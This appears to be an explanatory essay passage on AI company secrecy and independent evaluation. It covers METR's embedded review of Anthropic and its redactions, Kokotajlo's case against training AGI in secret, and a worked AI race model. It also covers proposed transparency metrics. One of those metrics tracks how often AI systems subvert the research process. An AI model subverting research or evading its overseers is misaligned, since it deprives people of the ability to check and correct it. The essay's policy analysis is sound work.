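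The motives would lead to different decisions about information that embarrasses the company without helping competitors much. A possible example is how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had planned to check this, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Competitors could learn something about strategy from the figure but very little about how to train a model, while the public could learn whether safety research was keeping up. Outsiders don't know why Anthropic dropped the check, so they can't treat the decision as proof of a bad motive. It does show that Anthropic decided which questions METR could answer, as well as what it could publish.

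Secrecy can also undermine the company's own proposals. On 12 September, while METR was at work, Anthropic's head Dario Amodei urged the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Governments and competitors would have to make large sacrifices to do that. They are more likely to agree if they can examine the evidence that research is accelerating, but Anthropic withheld much of the best evidence.

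Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of Shevlane's co-authors, made a broader argument against secrecy in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly everything people can. Kokotajlo expected that the first company to build it would hide it for months while using it to automate research and build still stronger systems. Only the leadership, a few teams and some security staff would know. He saw two dangers. The few alignment researchers inside would have to judge the system's safety without the wider field, surrounded by colleagues who wanted to press on, so they would be more likely to miss a serious flaw. The small group in charge would also gain enormous power before anyone outside knew there was a reason to restrain it.

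METR's assessment partly eases this fear. The public learned that Anthropic used stronger models than it sold and that they were probably speeding up its work, facts of the kind Kokotajlo expected companies to hide. But the public learned this only because Anthropic chose to invite METR. Kokotajlo's argument is also much stronger for abilities and safety evidence than for training methods. To judge whether a hidden system is dangerous, outside researchers need to know what it can do, how it behaves and how its developer tested it, but they often don't need to know how it was built. This suggests that Anthropic had a better case for redacting the details of bottlenecks than for redacting its forecasts.

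### Information in a race

A different argument for secrecy comes from game theory. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. They found that the danger can rise when the teams know more about each other, even if nobody learns a new technique.

Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions take time, so the team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins. The winner's chance of avoiding disaster is its *s*. Suppose there are two teams, *μ* is 1.5, and each team considers the other's success as bad as a disaster.

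If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose the same *s*. Cutting safety by a small amount δ raises a team's chance of winning by δ/*μ*. The team gains *s*δ/*μ* from this but loses δ/2, because it wins half the time and would then be less safe. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = *μ*/2, or 0.75.

If each team knows its own capability but not the other's, it chooses *s* = *c*/2. Weak teams take more risk, and stronger teams can't be as careful as before. If both capabilities are public, the team behind abandons safety altogether to try to catch up. The leader can then be only as careful as its lead allows, so with a lead of 0.2 it can choose an *s* of 0.2.

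| What the two teams know | Winner's average safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about capabilities | 0.75 | 25% |
| Only their own capability | 0.50 | 50% |
| Both capabilities | 0.48 | 52% |

Some of the model's assumptions fit the AI industry reasonably well. A few companies compete closely, precautions take time, and many people in the industry think the first very powerful system could be decisive. But the companies already learn a lot about one another from product launches, benchmarks and former colleagues, so they are near the bottom of the table, where more information makes little difference.

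The model also supports a different redaction from the one Anthropic made. In the model, knowing who is ahead raises the danger, and METR published a good clue to that in its headline. The forecasts and intermediate measures are similar clues, so the model gives some reason to withhold them. Details of bottlenecks could change a competitor's capability, which the model treats as fixed. The model still supports withholding them, because they could help new teams enter the race and the danger rises with the number of teams. With five teams instead of two and no information, each chooses *s* = *μ*/5, or 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. Withholding information that would help newcomers could therefore matter more than hiding who is leading.

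The model's largest omission is everyone who isn't racing, so no government can set rules. The teams also can't agree to slow down together. They know exactly how much danger each cut in safety brings, whereas real developers disagree about this and could learn from evidence. Armstrong and his co-authors give a sound reason not to publish a running comparison of the leaders' progress for its own sake, but their result is a poor guide to whether to publish evidence that might lead governments to stop the race.

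### Between secrecy and publication

METR's work at Anthropic is an example of a compromise in which a few outsiders see the evidence and share their conclusions with everyone else. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators place in banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

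The comparison with banks makes METR's position look stronger than it is. A bank examiner works for a government that can order the bank to change its behaviour, and the bank can't send the examiner away. METR depends on the companies it studies for access, and it acknowledges that it could lose access in the future if it criticises their redactions. It doesn't take payment from them, which removes one source of pressure, but it still has a reason to avoid criticism that might endanger its access.

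A narrow right of redaction is useful only if someone can tell when a company has exceeded it. Requiring disclosure of removals helps because readers who know something is missing can ask whether the stated reason fits, even if they can't judge the missing material itself. After the November report, they could compare METR's list of withheld topics with Anthropic's explanation. An evaluator that had to present an edited report as complete would be worse than no evaluator, because its reputation would lead readers to trust whatever the company had left in.

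Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should see the full report, by subpoena if necessary. This would give the evidence to people who can act on it without giving it to other developers, provided that legislators and their staff can keep it secret. They might also need an evaluator such as METR to explain the evidence, since even the researchers who produced it were unsure what it meant.

Companies could also publish regular measurements, so that less would depend on a single investigation. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, including how researchers divide their time, how much of the research budget is spent on machines rather than people, how often AI systems subvert the research process, and how well human reviewers catch the systems' errors. The metrics compensate for one another's weaknesses. If a company let AI make more high-stakes decisions while reviewers found more defects in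 the AI's work, the two figures together would be a stronger warning than either alone.

Some of these numbers are commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues recommend that governments collect them in confidence and perhaps publish industry-wide totals. Such totals would inform the public, but with so few leading companies, they would also reveal something to competitors. If three companies report, each can subtract its own figure and learn the sum of the other two. Chan and colleagues consider several figures promising for confidential reports, including the division of computing power, which Anthropic decided not to let METR check. They think outsiders could begin to estimate this division from public sources.

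Outsiders can already infer a lot, though only loosely, from one published number. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) put this figure into several standard economic models and found that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output in all of them. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues at METR disagreed with his conclusion. A researcher's output is also not the same as the speed at which AI models improve. Still, critics can test Kwa's assumptions one by one, which they can't do with METR's unpublished evidence.

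Publishing such measurements will become more important if public tests keep losing value. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that even public models are getting better at the skills AI research needs, and that these skills are getting harder to measure. As the tests become too easy, evaluators depend more on the internal records that companies are most reluctant to share.

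### Secrets and AI researchers

The same acceleration could help competitors more quickly rediscover whatever Anthropic withheld. If a competitor's research went twice as fast, it would rediscover a method in two months instead of four. The competitor may also not need to invent much. Leogao had argued against Leake that ideas are plentiful but knowledge of which ones work is scarce. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts. If AI can pick out the good ideas, a company gains less by hiding which published methods it uses.

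Competitors can also make the same discovery at almost the same time. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found the weaknesses in cryptography using their own unreleased models, so neither could have kept them secret from the other for long. The same could easily happen with training methods if both companies use similar systems to search for them.

But AI also helps the leader. If Anthropic's best internal models speed up research more than the models its competitors can use, Anthropic may discover new methods faster than its competitors can rediscover old ones. Its number of secrets would then grow, even though each one stayed secret for less time. The supply of chips limits this advantage, because automated researchers still need chips to test their ideas. It limits competitors more, since most have fewer chips.

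Automation could also make leaks rarer. Conjecture had calculated that the risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know a secret, and a company whose research is done mostly by AI needs fewer people who know the details. Fewer of them will later take that knowledge to a competitor. But fewer people would also be able to warn the public if the company misjudged the danger, and an embedded evaluator might be the only outsider able to notice the mistake.
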